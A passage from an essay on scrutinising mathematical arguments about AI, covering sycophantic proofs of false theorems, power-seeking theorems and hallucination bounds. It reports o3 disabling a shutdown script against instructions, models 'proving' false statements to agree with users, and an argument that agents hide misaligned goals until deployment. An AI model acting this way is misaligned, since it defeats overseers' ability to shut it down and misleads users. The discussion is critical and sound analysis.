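The overall effect is statistically significant but modest, about a fifth of the standard deviation between participants. Eriksson reports no effect among people with medical degrees, but that group of sixteen is too small to rule out a fairly large one. He also notes that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between fields.

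Participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work and saw only abstracts. A commenter on Language Log's *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames* pointed out that readers of an abstract might reasonably expect the full paper to explain the model. The post itself takes the experiment to show only that irrelevant mathematics sometimes impresses readers who don't understand it. That is enough to justify rereading an argument with its equations covered, as a precaution, and asking what they add.

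### Why language models make the problem worse

A chatbot can now produce a page of entropy formulas for someone who has never studied information theory. Paul Ginsparg, who founded the preprint repository arXiv, told Singh (2025) that he and his son once asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. They gave it no technical content, but in under five minutes it wrote a professional-looking paper with figures and references and explained how to submit it to arXiv. arXiv's moderators used to be able to judge many submissions at a glance, but Ginsparg says they now have to follow the logic to see that something is badly wrong. The repository's rejection rate has risen sharply since 2023.

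Models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured this on false theorems in *BrokenMath*. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, had a model turn each into a plausible false statement, and asked an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist to refine the results. In one example, the original problem was to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't real, and the altered version was to prove that all its roots are real.

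Ten models attempted the 504 altered problems. GPT-5 did best but still offered proofs of 29.0% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2%. An AI judge classified the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

Some of these failures reflect inability more than agreement, because a model that can't solve the original problem will struggle to notice the change. Among the problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" the false version of 47.7% of those it couldn't solve in their original form and 21.5% of those it could. Inability is a weaker explanation for the second group, because the model had solved the original problems. Better prompts and extra training reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

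Newer models are much better at mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. It also reports that models tested on 87 false statements based on recent research papers still frequently claim to prove them. Neither paper covers later models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

A chatbot's answers to simple questions can mislead users about how far to trust it on harder ones. According to *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), false assertions from a supposed expert lowered models' accuracy on easy maths problems by only about 3% on average. A user who sees a chatbot firmly correct an arithmetic mistake may then trust its praise for a theorem that neither of them can check.

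### The *Physics Letters B* episode

In late 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu announced what he thought was the first published article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI, in this case GPT-5. *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* describes his method, in which one instance of a model proposes steps, separate instances check them, and a person oversees the process. Hsu warned that such models make things up, and the Manifold podcast page for *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI* compares them to a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague".

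*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) appeared in *Physics Letters B* after peer review. In nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics, unlike the ordinary theory, the rule for how a system's state changes depends on the state itself. Hsu asked whether these versions can be compatible with relativity.

In relativity, there is no single correct way to divide spacetime into moments, so predictions must not depend on how we divide it. GPT-5's idea is to use this requirement as a test. If we move the present forward slightly at one place, and then at another too far away for any signal to pass between them, the result must be the same as if we had moved it in the opposite order.

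Hsu applied the test to three nonlinear theories, and two failed. The third, a version of a proposal by Steven Weinberg, passed if operations at distant places were assumed to be able to happen in either order. Hsu then argued that nonlinear theories don't preserve this property, and concluded that they generally conflict with relativity.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, at first saw no mathematical error in the paper. His blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) originally called it merely unnecessary, because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had settled the main question 35 years earlier. On 7 December he added that the paper had a worse problem, which he explains in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In both theories that failed the test, what happens at one place depends directly on conditions elsewhere. Linear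 theories with this non-locality also fail, so the test detects non-locality rather than nonlinearity.

Gisin and Polchinski had shown a problem with the theory that passed. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled particles, and the way Bob's particle changes depends on its average spin. That average is zero until Alice measures her particle. The average then jumps, however far away Bob is, and his particle starts to change differently. The test doesn't involve measurements, so it cannot detect this.

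Hsu suggested in the comments under Oppenheim's post that his conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought, since one of the failed theories, by Kaplan and Rajendran, was designed to escape Gisin and Polchinski's argument. Another physicist, Kajuri, partly agreed, writing in *AI's First Physics Paper* that the test could be useful against theories of that kind. But Kajuri also noticed a slip that a reader could catch without knowing much physics. Hsu's argument against Weinberg's theory shows only that the order of distant operations *might* come to matter, but his conclusion requires that it does.

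In February 2026, Diósi argued in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* that the order never matters in a local theory like Weinberg's, so the paper's central claim is false. Oppenheim thinks Weinberg's theory violates relativity, while Diósi thinks its equation is consistent with relativity and that the faster-than-light signals come from how measurement changes the state. More recently, Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, proposed a nonlinear theory with a different rule for measurement. By their analysis, it respects relativity and allows no such signals. If they are right, nonlinearity alone doesn't rule a theory out.

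Hsu's defence supports the claim that the test can exclude some non-local theories, which is narrower than the claim he published. He defined his symbols and much of the algebra was sound, so the paper wasn't pseudo-rigorous throughout. However, the formalism mostly addressed a different question from the one it appeared to answer.

Oppenheim asked three other AI models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to review the paper, and none identified the error until he pointed them towards it. GPT-5.1 then wrote that his challenge "was exactly the right one". Models agree so readily that this endorsement is about as weak a piece of evidence as their earlier failure to object.

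### Judge the mathematics, not its origin

It would now be a serious mistake to distrust mathematics just because AI wrote it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, for example, have full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. In September 2026, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, stating that language models can "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". The signatories are critical of AI companies, so they had no reason to flatter them. They complain about haste, missing credit to earlier work and the loss of human understanding, but not about false proofs.

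Physics has good examples too. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Peter Woit of Columbia University responded to Hsu's paper by predicting a "tsunami of slop". But in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, he welcomed a result that relied on a proof led by GPT-6 Astra. A physicist had refined the proof over several rounds with the model and outside experts. Oppenheim used Claude Opus 4.5 to polish his critique of Hsu and simulate a round of peer review, which doesn't affect whether his argument is right.

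arXiv's rules also target unchecked work more than AI itself. In May 2026, 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. Examples include invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, authors must get each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. The rule should catch careless authors, but an author can delete a chatbot's remarks without fixing a single proof.

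The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, from June 2026, includes recommendations on disclosing the use of AI and on human responsibility for the results. *Anomalous current fluctuations in the stochastic XNOR hopping model* (2026), a physics paper that followed these recommendations, discloses that its author used AI extensively and carefully checked every derivation in the paper, but had not checked every technical argument in a companion paper containing the mathematics. Readers therefore know that the companion paper needs more scrutiny.

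Online advice for people who think a chatbot has helped them make a breakthrough is to state a specific claim that could be false, test it, and consult a leading model that has not seen the project. The advice includes deciding beforehand how to react to the model's answer. Critics reply that theoretical work doesn't always involve an experiment, and that a model's objections can be wrong. For a theorem, the natural substitute for an experiment is to search for counterexamples.

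### Practice: an "alignment gap"

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can ever completely specify harm for an AI. O is the true classification of states as harmful or harmless, and I is the information in the system's specification. According to the central theorem, whenever O is "external" to the specification,

I(O; I) < H(O).

H(O) is the entropy of O. I(O; I) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the specification reduces uncertainty about O. Young calls the difference between them the alignment gap.

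What do these random variables range over? Young defines O as a function that gives each state a verdict, but doesn't supply a probability distribution. There are three natural ways to fill the gap:

- Nothing is random, and O is one fixed function. Then both sides are zero, and the theorem claims that 0 < 0.
- The state is random, O is its true verdict, and I is the specification's verdict. If the specification copies O, both sides are equal and the theorem is false.
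- The correct classification is itself uncertain. The gap then equals H(O|I), the uncertainty about O that remains once we know the specification. The theorem says that some uncertainty remains, but the proof begins by assuming that O "contains information not present in I", which is the same claim.

Defining "external" doesn't fix the theorem. If the word only means that the verdicts come from outside the system, the specification can still be written to reproduce them. If it means that no specification can capture them fully, the theorem's conclusion restates its assumption.

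Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values for better-aligned systems. But a specification that labels every harmful state safe and every safe state harmful would get a perfect score of 1. Reversing its verdict always gives the true one, so the mutual information is as high as possible.

In a worked example, people label 1,000 medical scenarios, and Young treats an entropy of 0.8 bits as a sign of high disagreement. But if everyone agrees about every scenario and about 24% of the scenarios are harmful, the entropy of the labels is also 0.8 bits.

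Young also cites the data processing inequality to support a further conjecture, using it to claim that H(O) is at least H(S), where H(S) measures the ambiguity of words such as "harm". The inequality applies when a variable Z depends on X only through Y, in which case Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. Young doesn't identify three such variables. If "harm" has four equally likely meanings, H(S) is 2 bits. If O is a yes-or-no verdict, H(O) is at most 1 bit, so the claim is false under that reading.

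It is still plausible that people disagree about harm and that AI systems should therefore be able to act safely when their specification is incomplete. That idea needs evidence about people and systems, which the theorem doesn't provide. Young calls the proof a sketch and asks for feedback, including from measure theorists, whose field covers how to define the probability space the proof lacks.

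### A fifteen-minute triage

1. *Three minutes.* Copy out the main theorem and define each symbol in your own words, using only the paper.
2. *Two minutes.* For every probability, average or entropy, write down what is random and where its distribution comes from.
3. *Two minutes.* Substitute the definitions and check whether the conclusion repeats an assumption.
4. *Three minutes.* Try a constant, a perfect copy and an exact opposite.
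5. *Two minutes.* Look up one borrowed theorem and compare its conditions with the paper's use of it.
6. *Three minutes.* Open a new conversation with a strong model, paste in only the definitions and the theorem, and ask for a counterexample.

The request to the model could be "Find a case that meets every assumption but violates the conclusion, and make it simple enough to check by hand." It is better not to say who wrote the theorem or ask whether it is good, because the model can answer that with praise. For Hsu's paper, a useful request would have been "Name a theory that passes this test but is known to allow faster-than-light signals", and the paper's own first example is such a theory.

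Any counterexample a model gives needs checking by hand. Some of the false statements in BrokenMath call for a counterexample where none exists, so a model may invent one for a true theorem. A model's failure to find a counterexample is only weak evidence that the theorem is true, so the proof still needs checking.

If the first two steps fail, the reader can stop and ask the author one question, such as "What is the probability distribution of O?" An author with a real theorem can usually answer in a sentence.

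## Testing the assumptions against real AI systems

The fourth check is whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the real system. The first step is to list every assumption. Authors usually state what their proof assumes, but often leave out what their prediction assumes. The filter's engineers, for example, stated the assumption that messages come from D, but not the assumption that an attacker's messages would too.

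### Sorting the list

Each assumption on the list then gets one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence that settles it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True | The system's design or code | Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic |
| Roughly true | A measurement of the error, and a theorem that allows errors of that size | An agent falls short of the best possible success rate by at most δ, in the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues |
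| False but removable | A proof of the same conclusion without the assumption | The agent sees the whole state, which a later version of that theorem doesn't need |
| False and essential | A case where the assumption fails, the others hold, and the conclusion is false | A verifier can only observe behaviour, in Agarwal's theorem. A verifier that reads θ in the file escapes it |

A theorem might be provable without an assumption that its known proof uses. Showing that the assumption is essential requires a counterexample, such as the one physicists eventually found to John von Neumann's proof about hidden variables in quantum mechanics. Until someone finds a counterexample or a proof that doesn't need the assumption, treating it as essential is safest.

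"Roughly true" also needs care when an attacker can look for the exceptions, as with the filter.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Many arguments about AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same means, such as money or staying switched on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) presents the first formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do.

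Their setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states, knows which one, and chooses an action. The state and the action together fix the probability of each possible next state. The reward R depends only on the state, and the agent's score is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, almost nothing counts beyond the first steps. When it is near 1, the distant future counts nearly as much as the present. V*(s) is the average score of an optimal policy that starts in state s.

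Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of V*(s) − R(s)

The average runs over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either stop or carry on. Stopping leads to outcome A, permanent shutdown. Carrying on leads to a junction where the agent chooses between outcomes B, C and D, which are also permanent. Every reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state with only one possible future has a POWER of 0.5, the average of one draw. The junction has a POWER of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws. Carrying on therefore "seeks power" compared with stopping.

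Whether it is also optimal depends on the rewards, and here Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument. Assume that γ is so close to 1 that only the final outcome matters:

1. Take a reward function under which stopping is best, such as 10 for A, 5 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D.
2. Swap the rewards of A and B. Now B is worth 10, so carrying on is best.
3. Swapping A with C, or A with D, has the same effect.
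4. So each arrangement that favours stopping has three partners that favour carrying on, and no two arrangements share a partner. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four numbers, 6 favour stopping and 18 favour carrying on.

By the general theorem, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function's rewards over the states favour the action with more options as favour the other. Action A counts as having more options than action B only if states can be renamed so that everything the agent could do after B becomes part of what it could do after A. For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, a further result shows that, for any given final state, most rearrangements favour avoiding it, provided others are available. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost.

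More power doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action has a POWER of 0.75 and the other 0.67. Yet with random rewards, the first is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals.

Preserving options can also be harmless. The same theorem suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, since breaking it rules out futures in which the vase is whole. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

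### Which assumption does the work?

If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Carrying on is then optimal 75% of the time.

Suppose that developers have trained the agent to accept shutdown, so that A's reward is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5 while the other three stay between 0 and 1. Half the time, A's reward is above 1 and none of the others can be higher. The rest of the time, A's reward is some number a between 0.5 and 1, and the chance that at least one of the other three is higher is 1 − a³, which averages about 53%. Carrying on is therefore optimal only about 27% of the time.

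The theorem is still true in this case. It compares four arrangements, each of which gives the higher range to a different one of A, B, C and D. Carrying on is optimal about 91% of the time when B, C or D has the higher range, and exactly 75% of the time on average across all four arrangements. But the developers built only the arrangement in which A has the higher range, so the average is a poor guide to their agent.

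Early versions of the paper assumed independent, identically distributed rewards. The published theorem doesn't, but using it to predict an agent's behaviour requires a similar assumption, that all rearrangements of the rewards are about equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

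### Agents that are trained and imperfect

Real agents don't act optimally, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the power-seeking result doesn't require them to. Its theorem covers any rule that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses between a small set of outcomes and a larger one. The rule is retargetable if rearranging the setting can move its choice from the small set to the larger one. If every setting that leads to the small set has n rearrangements that lead to the larger one, and no two of these settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. In the example, n is 3, which gives 75% again.

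This theorem is broad enough to cover a rule that ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random, because that rule avoids A three times out of four. So "tend to seek power" in the title applies to some decision-makers that aren't seeking anything. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always picks A. A company might want an assistant that takes on whatever task a user sets but accepts shutdown during any of them. Turner and Tadepalli list decision-making that isn't retargetable among the cases where their results don't apply.

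"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" suggests that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very few rewards, the algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards for items in other rooms doesn't change its behaviour. Go-Explore, which explores much more of the game, can probably learn to fetch whichever item has the highest reward.

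Neither paper models how training selects a goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addressed this by considering only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit. When researchers moved the coin, agents ignored it and ran to the end.

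Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't determine the rewards of the new states, so swapping them produces another goal that fits training equally well. If a goal makes shutdown best, shutdown must have a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to, because repeated rewards add up. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of these states gives a goal that avoids shutdown. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, which is 99% if n is 99.

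To get from this share of goals to a probability, the paper assumes that training picks at random from the goals that fit, with each equally likely. It lists this among the simplifying assumptions for future work to relax.

Turner has since rejected this way of reasoning. One objection is that reward adjusts a network during training, and a network adjusted in this way need not end up trying to get reward. Another is that counting every possibility equally leads to false predictions elsewhere. Suppose a network is trained to add four-digit numbers on about a thousand examples. Nearly all functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to the other hundred million problems, yet networks trained like this do learn to add. Training strongly favours some of the functions that fit, and we can't tell which by counting them. Turner now regards both power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting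 arguments and regrets the thousands of hours spent on them. Turner still worries, however, about people deliberately building autonomous agents and giving them large projects.

The assumptions can now be sorted for an agent built on a large language model.

| Assumption | Does it hold? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has finitely many states | Nearly, since it runs on a finite computer | Roughly true |
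| It sees the whole state | No | False, and removable in at least some settings |
| It acts optimally | No | False but removable |
| It gives the distant future a lot of weight | Unclear | Essential: if only the next step counts, the 75% falls to 50% |
| A different goal could make it refuse shutdown | Varies between models | Essential: a rule that always accepts shutdown escapes the theorem |
| Shutdown is one outcome among many | Depends on how one divides up outcomes | Essential |
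| All rearrangements of its goals are equally likely | No | False and essential |

The assumptions in the last two rows come from modeling the world as a set of states and then making a prediction, not from the 2021 theorem itself.

### What philosophers argue now

The recent debate is mostly about how to get from a count to a prediction. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. The second, stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will pursue power. The argument for an AI catastrophe depends on the third, that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare. Likewise, an agent could seek power in Turner's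 sense because it wants to save the whales.

A defender could reply that preserving options requires taking resources from people, who might otherwise use them to interfere. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who answers that disempowering people may also close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Nobody has a theorem that compares these effects.

Thorstad also asks what would happen if developers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland offered 97 final outcomes against B, C and D, 97% of arrangements would favour entering it. One could object that any intelligent agent would see that all these states are much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this objection, but points out that anyone who makes it has given up on counting states, which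 was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. Perhaps defenders could count only differences that would matter under a realistic goal. The outside world surely has more of those than Dreamland, but the conclusion would then rest on a judgement about realistic goals and no longer on symmetry.

Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about how someone will behave by rearranging their values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would turn Thorstad into a robber, but Thorstad wasn't as likely to rob her as to help her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of arrangements that favor crime without making Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

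This objection is correct about what the theorem can show, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have good values. Thorstad had a human upbringing, and the question in dispute is whether training has the same effect on an AI. Thorstad offers some evidence that it might: when asked whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This evidence is weak because a model can explain a rule correctly in conversation and still break it during a task.

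*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. It accepts that the idea has limited use for prediction, since in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options. It argues that predictions are more likely to succeed when an agent has a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. If so, the theorems may have little bearing on today's assistants and more on a future system that could take control of a country. The paper doesn't claim to show that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky.

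### Do trained models behave this way?

Some models have resisted shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. In some runs, o3 disabled the shutdown script, even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Models from several other companies complied with the same instruction.

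This result fits the theorem's conclusion but is only weak evidence for the theorem. All the models faced the same outcomes, so the number of outcomes can't explain why they behaved differently, but differences in training could. Palisade suggested that training on maths and coding problems may reward models for getting around obstacles. To test the theorem directly, researchers would need to train many agents on rearranged rewards and check whether the share that avoids shutdown rises with the number of alternatives.

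*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion but relies much less on counting. It agrees that many goals give an agent reasons to seek power, and adds that training would reinforce such goals. An agent with a broad, misaligned goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Behaving well would earn it high reward, which would strengthen the goal. Once the agent detected that training was over, it would seek power more openly.

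This argument also has assumptions, including that the agent has a broad goal and can tell training from deployment. Researchers can test these assumptions on particular systems, unlike the claim that all rearrangements are equally likely. The o3 result gives some support to the idea that training can reinforce resistance to shutdown, but it is little evidence about agents that hide their aims, because o3 sabotaged the script in plain view.

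### When false assumptions do no harm

Many useful theories have false assumptions, but defending an idealised theorem on those grounds requires a record of successful predictions, which the power-seeking theorems don't yet have. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions.

Without such a record, the defence works if someone can show that the conclusion changes little when the assumption is wrong by as much as it is in practice. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum assumes swings too small to measure. At 20 degrees to each side, the true period is only about 0.8% longer than the formula gives, so a clockmaker can use the formula with a small correction. At 90 degrees it is 18% longer, and the clockmaker needs a better formula.

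Turner once defended studying optimal policies in a similar way, comparing it to treating a cow as a sphere to work out how it would roll downhill. Another researcher replied that some idealisations replace the thing being studied with something different. An optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computing power, and would resemble a complete cheat sheet more than a skill. Turner later agreed with the critic. Even so, the 2022 theorem shows that assuming optimality was mostly harmless, because retargetable decision-makers have the same tendency even when they aren't optimal.

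The assumption that all arrangements are equally likely does much worse. If developers raise the range of A's reward by c, where c is between 0 and 1, the probability that carrying on is optimal becomes

3/4 − c + c⁴/4

The chance that carrying on is optimal falls from 75% to about 50% when c is only 0.25. Adding more options doesn't prevent this kind of drop. With 1,000 outcomes to choose from instead of three, carrying on is optimal 99.9% of the time if c is 0, but just under 50% of the time if c is 0.5. Training can also make carrying on more likely to be optimal. If rewards for finishing tasks lower A's range by 0.5, the chance rises to 98% in the original three-outcome example.

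A forecast of whether a particular model will resist shutdown depends mainly on what its training rewarded, which the theorem does not cover. But the theorem does show that an agent can have reason to avoid shutdown even if its goal has nothing to do with survival or power. That is a good reason to run shutdown tests on agents with ordinary tasks, as Palisade did with maths problems.

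## Working out what an impossibility theorem rules out in practice

The fifth check is to work out what the conclusion changes. An impossibility theorem rules out meeting a full list of requirements, but people can often accept slightly less. The reader can therefore relax each requirement a little, one at a time, and see what becomes possible. Four relaxations cover most cases.

| Requirement | Relaxed version | Example |
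|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | Approximately right | A delivery route at most 50% longer than the shortest one |
| Works on every input | Works on typical inputs | A spam filter that does well on ordinary mail |
| Deterministic | May toss coins | Computers that break a deadlock at random |
| Always answers | Sometimes abstains | A harm scanner that is unsure about some programs, which escapes Rice's theorem |

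Then put numbers in. How far does each requirement have to give way, and what does that cost?

### Agreement among unreliable computers

A bank that keeps its records on several computers needs all the computers to agree on whether a payment went through. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages may be delayed without limit and one computer may fail. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the theorem settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

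In the formal version, each computer starts with a 0 or a 1. The protocol has to meet three requirements:

- No two computers decide on different values.
- Both values are possible outcomes, which excludes a protocol that always picks 0.
- Some computer eventually decides, even if one computer stops without warning.

The network delivers every message exactly once, but possibly very late and out of order. The computers have no synchronised clocks, so they can't distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one.

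Call a situation open if the computers could still end up with either value. The proof shows that an unlucky order of events can keep the situation open forever:

1. Some starting situation is open. Suppose none were. Some starts would then always lead to 0 and others always to 1. Turn one of the first kind into one of the second by changing the computers' starting values one at a time. At some point, changing a single computer's value flips the outcome. But if that computer stops before it sends anything, the others have to decide without knowing its value, so they decide the same way in both cases. That is a contradiction.
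2. In any open situation, the network can deliver any waiting message at some point and still leave the situation open. Suppose it couldn't. Then for some message, delivering it now would fix the outcome at one value, and delivering it one step later would fix it at the other. If that extra step happens at a different computer, the order of the two events makes no difference. If it happens at the same computer, let that computer pause. The others have to decide without it, and they can't tell which order occurred. Either way, we have a contradiction.
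3. Repeat the second step forever, always taking the oldest message for the next computer in line. Every message arrives, and nobody ever decides.

No computer actually fails in this endless run. The run can occur just because a computer might fail, which means no computer can safely wait for any other.

Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice", and suggested requiring a decision only with probability 1 or making realistic assumptions about timing. They also proved that a deterministic protocol works if most of the computers are running at the start and none of them stops partway through.

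Randomisation helps because the endless run needs a precise schedule, which coin tosses disrupt. In a protocol that Michael Ben-Or published in 1983, the computers exchange their values in rounds. A computer that learns of a majority value adopts it, and one that doesn't picks a value at random. With five computers, of which at most two may fail, the chance that all of them end a round with the same value is at least 1 in 32, whatever the network does. They decide in the next round. The chance that they still disagree after 500 rounds is at most (31/32)^500, or about one in eight million. An endless run remains possible, but its probability is zero. The same calculation for 50 computers gives a chance of about one in 10^15 per round, so later protocols have the computers share a coin.

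Most systems in use today rely on timing instead. In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed that agreement is possible if delays eventually stay below some limit, even if nobody knows what the limit is or when it starts to hold. Leslie Lamport's Paxos protocol and the later Raft protocol work under assumptions of this kind. One computer leads, and if the others receive no messages from it for a while, they elect a new leader. The old leader may only be slow, but every decision needs the support of a majority, and any two majorities share at least one computer, so a mistaken election delays the system but never causes disagreement. Raft's designers suggested waiting a random time between 150 and 300 milliseconds before starting an election, so that two computers rarely try to become leader at once.

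Engineers kept the requirement that the computers never disagree and gave up the guarantee that they always reach a decision. On a normal network, this means a short pause when a leader fails. The theorem still rules out a product that guarantees both on any network, however slow.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. Several theorems are supposed to show that this is unavoidable, and the conditions they place on the model are very different.

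Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued in *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (2024) that every language model must hallucinate. They take any list of models that a program can generate, including each model at each stage of its training, and a list of all possible questions. They assume that every model always gives some output. They then define a "truth" in which the correct answer to the first question is one that the first model doesn't give, the correct answer to the second is one that neither of the first two models gives, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on all but finitely many questions.

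The proof constructs a ground truth solely to make the models wrong, so the theorem gives no error rate for real questions, such as who wrote *Middlemarch*. Its definition of hallucination also includes answering "I don't know", because that differs from the correct answer. Otherwise, a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and the theorem would be false.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) proves a lower bound on how often language models make false statements about arbitrary facts, like birthdays, that nobody could work out from other facts. The bound depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly speaking, if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements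 occur. The rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus a correction for any miscalibration.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is a good estimate of how often facts missing from that data will come up. A calibrated model has to give those missing facts about the right total probability. But if the data doesn't include a person's birthday, the model can't distinguish the true date from the other 364, so most of that probability goes to false statements. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

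*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends this to questions and answers. It compares producing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. For a base model, which has only learned to predict text, the rate of false statements is at least about twice the rate of misjudgements, again with some corrections. The paper also describes a system that avoids this bound by answering only from a database and a calculator, and responding "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated, because people don't write "I don't know" nearly that often.

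| Theorem | Requirements that conflict | Minimum error | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | The model always outputs something, and it is correct on every question whatever the truth is | None for real questions | Stop counting "I don't know" as an error, or accept errors on contrived questions |
| Kalai and Vempala, 2024 | The model is calibrated, has seen limited data about arbitrary facts, and never states a falsehood | About the share of facts that appear once | Give up calibration, or look the facts up |
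| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 | The base model is roughly calibrated, sometimes misjudges validity, and never states a falsehood | About twice the rate of misjudgements | Abstain when unsure |

This explains an apparent contradiction between collaborators. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (November 2026), Vempala calls them inevitable because models "are calibrated to a limited dataset". Both are right because Vempala is describing a model that has to guess.

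If abstaining works, why do models still guess? Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with probability p of being right should guess only if

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k/(1 + k).

Most tests set k, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0, so any guess is worth making. With k = 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and with k = 9, more than 90%. The newest version of this work, published in *Nature* in 2026, proposes "open rubrics" that tell the model how its answers will be scored.

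OpenAI reports results for two of its 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini abstained on 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. It made about two-thirds fewer errors and its accuracy was two percentage points lower, though the models differ in other ways too. The remaining 26% shows that this relaxation is limited by a model's ability to recognise what it doesn't know.

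These theorems rule out a model that answers every question about obscure facts from memory and is never wrong. A developer can still build a model that looks facts up and declines to answer some questions, but must then decide how many unanswered questions users will tolerate.

### Theoretical breakthroughs with almost no practical effect

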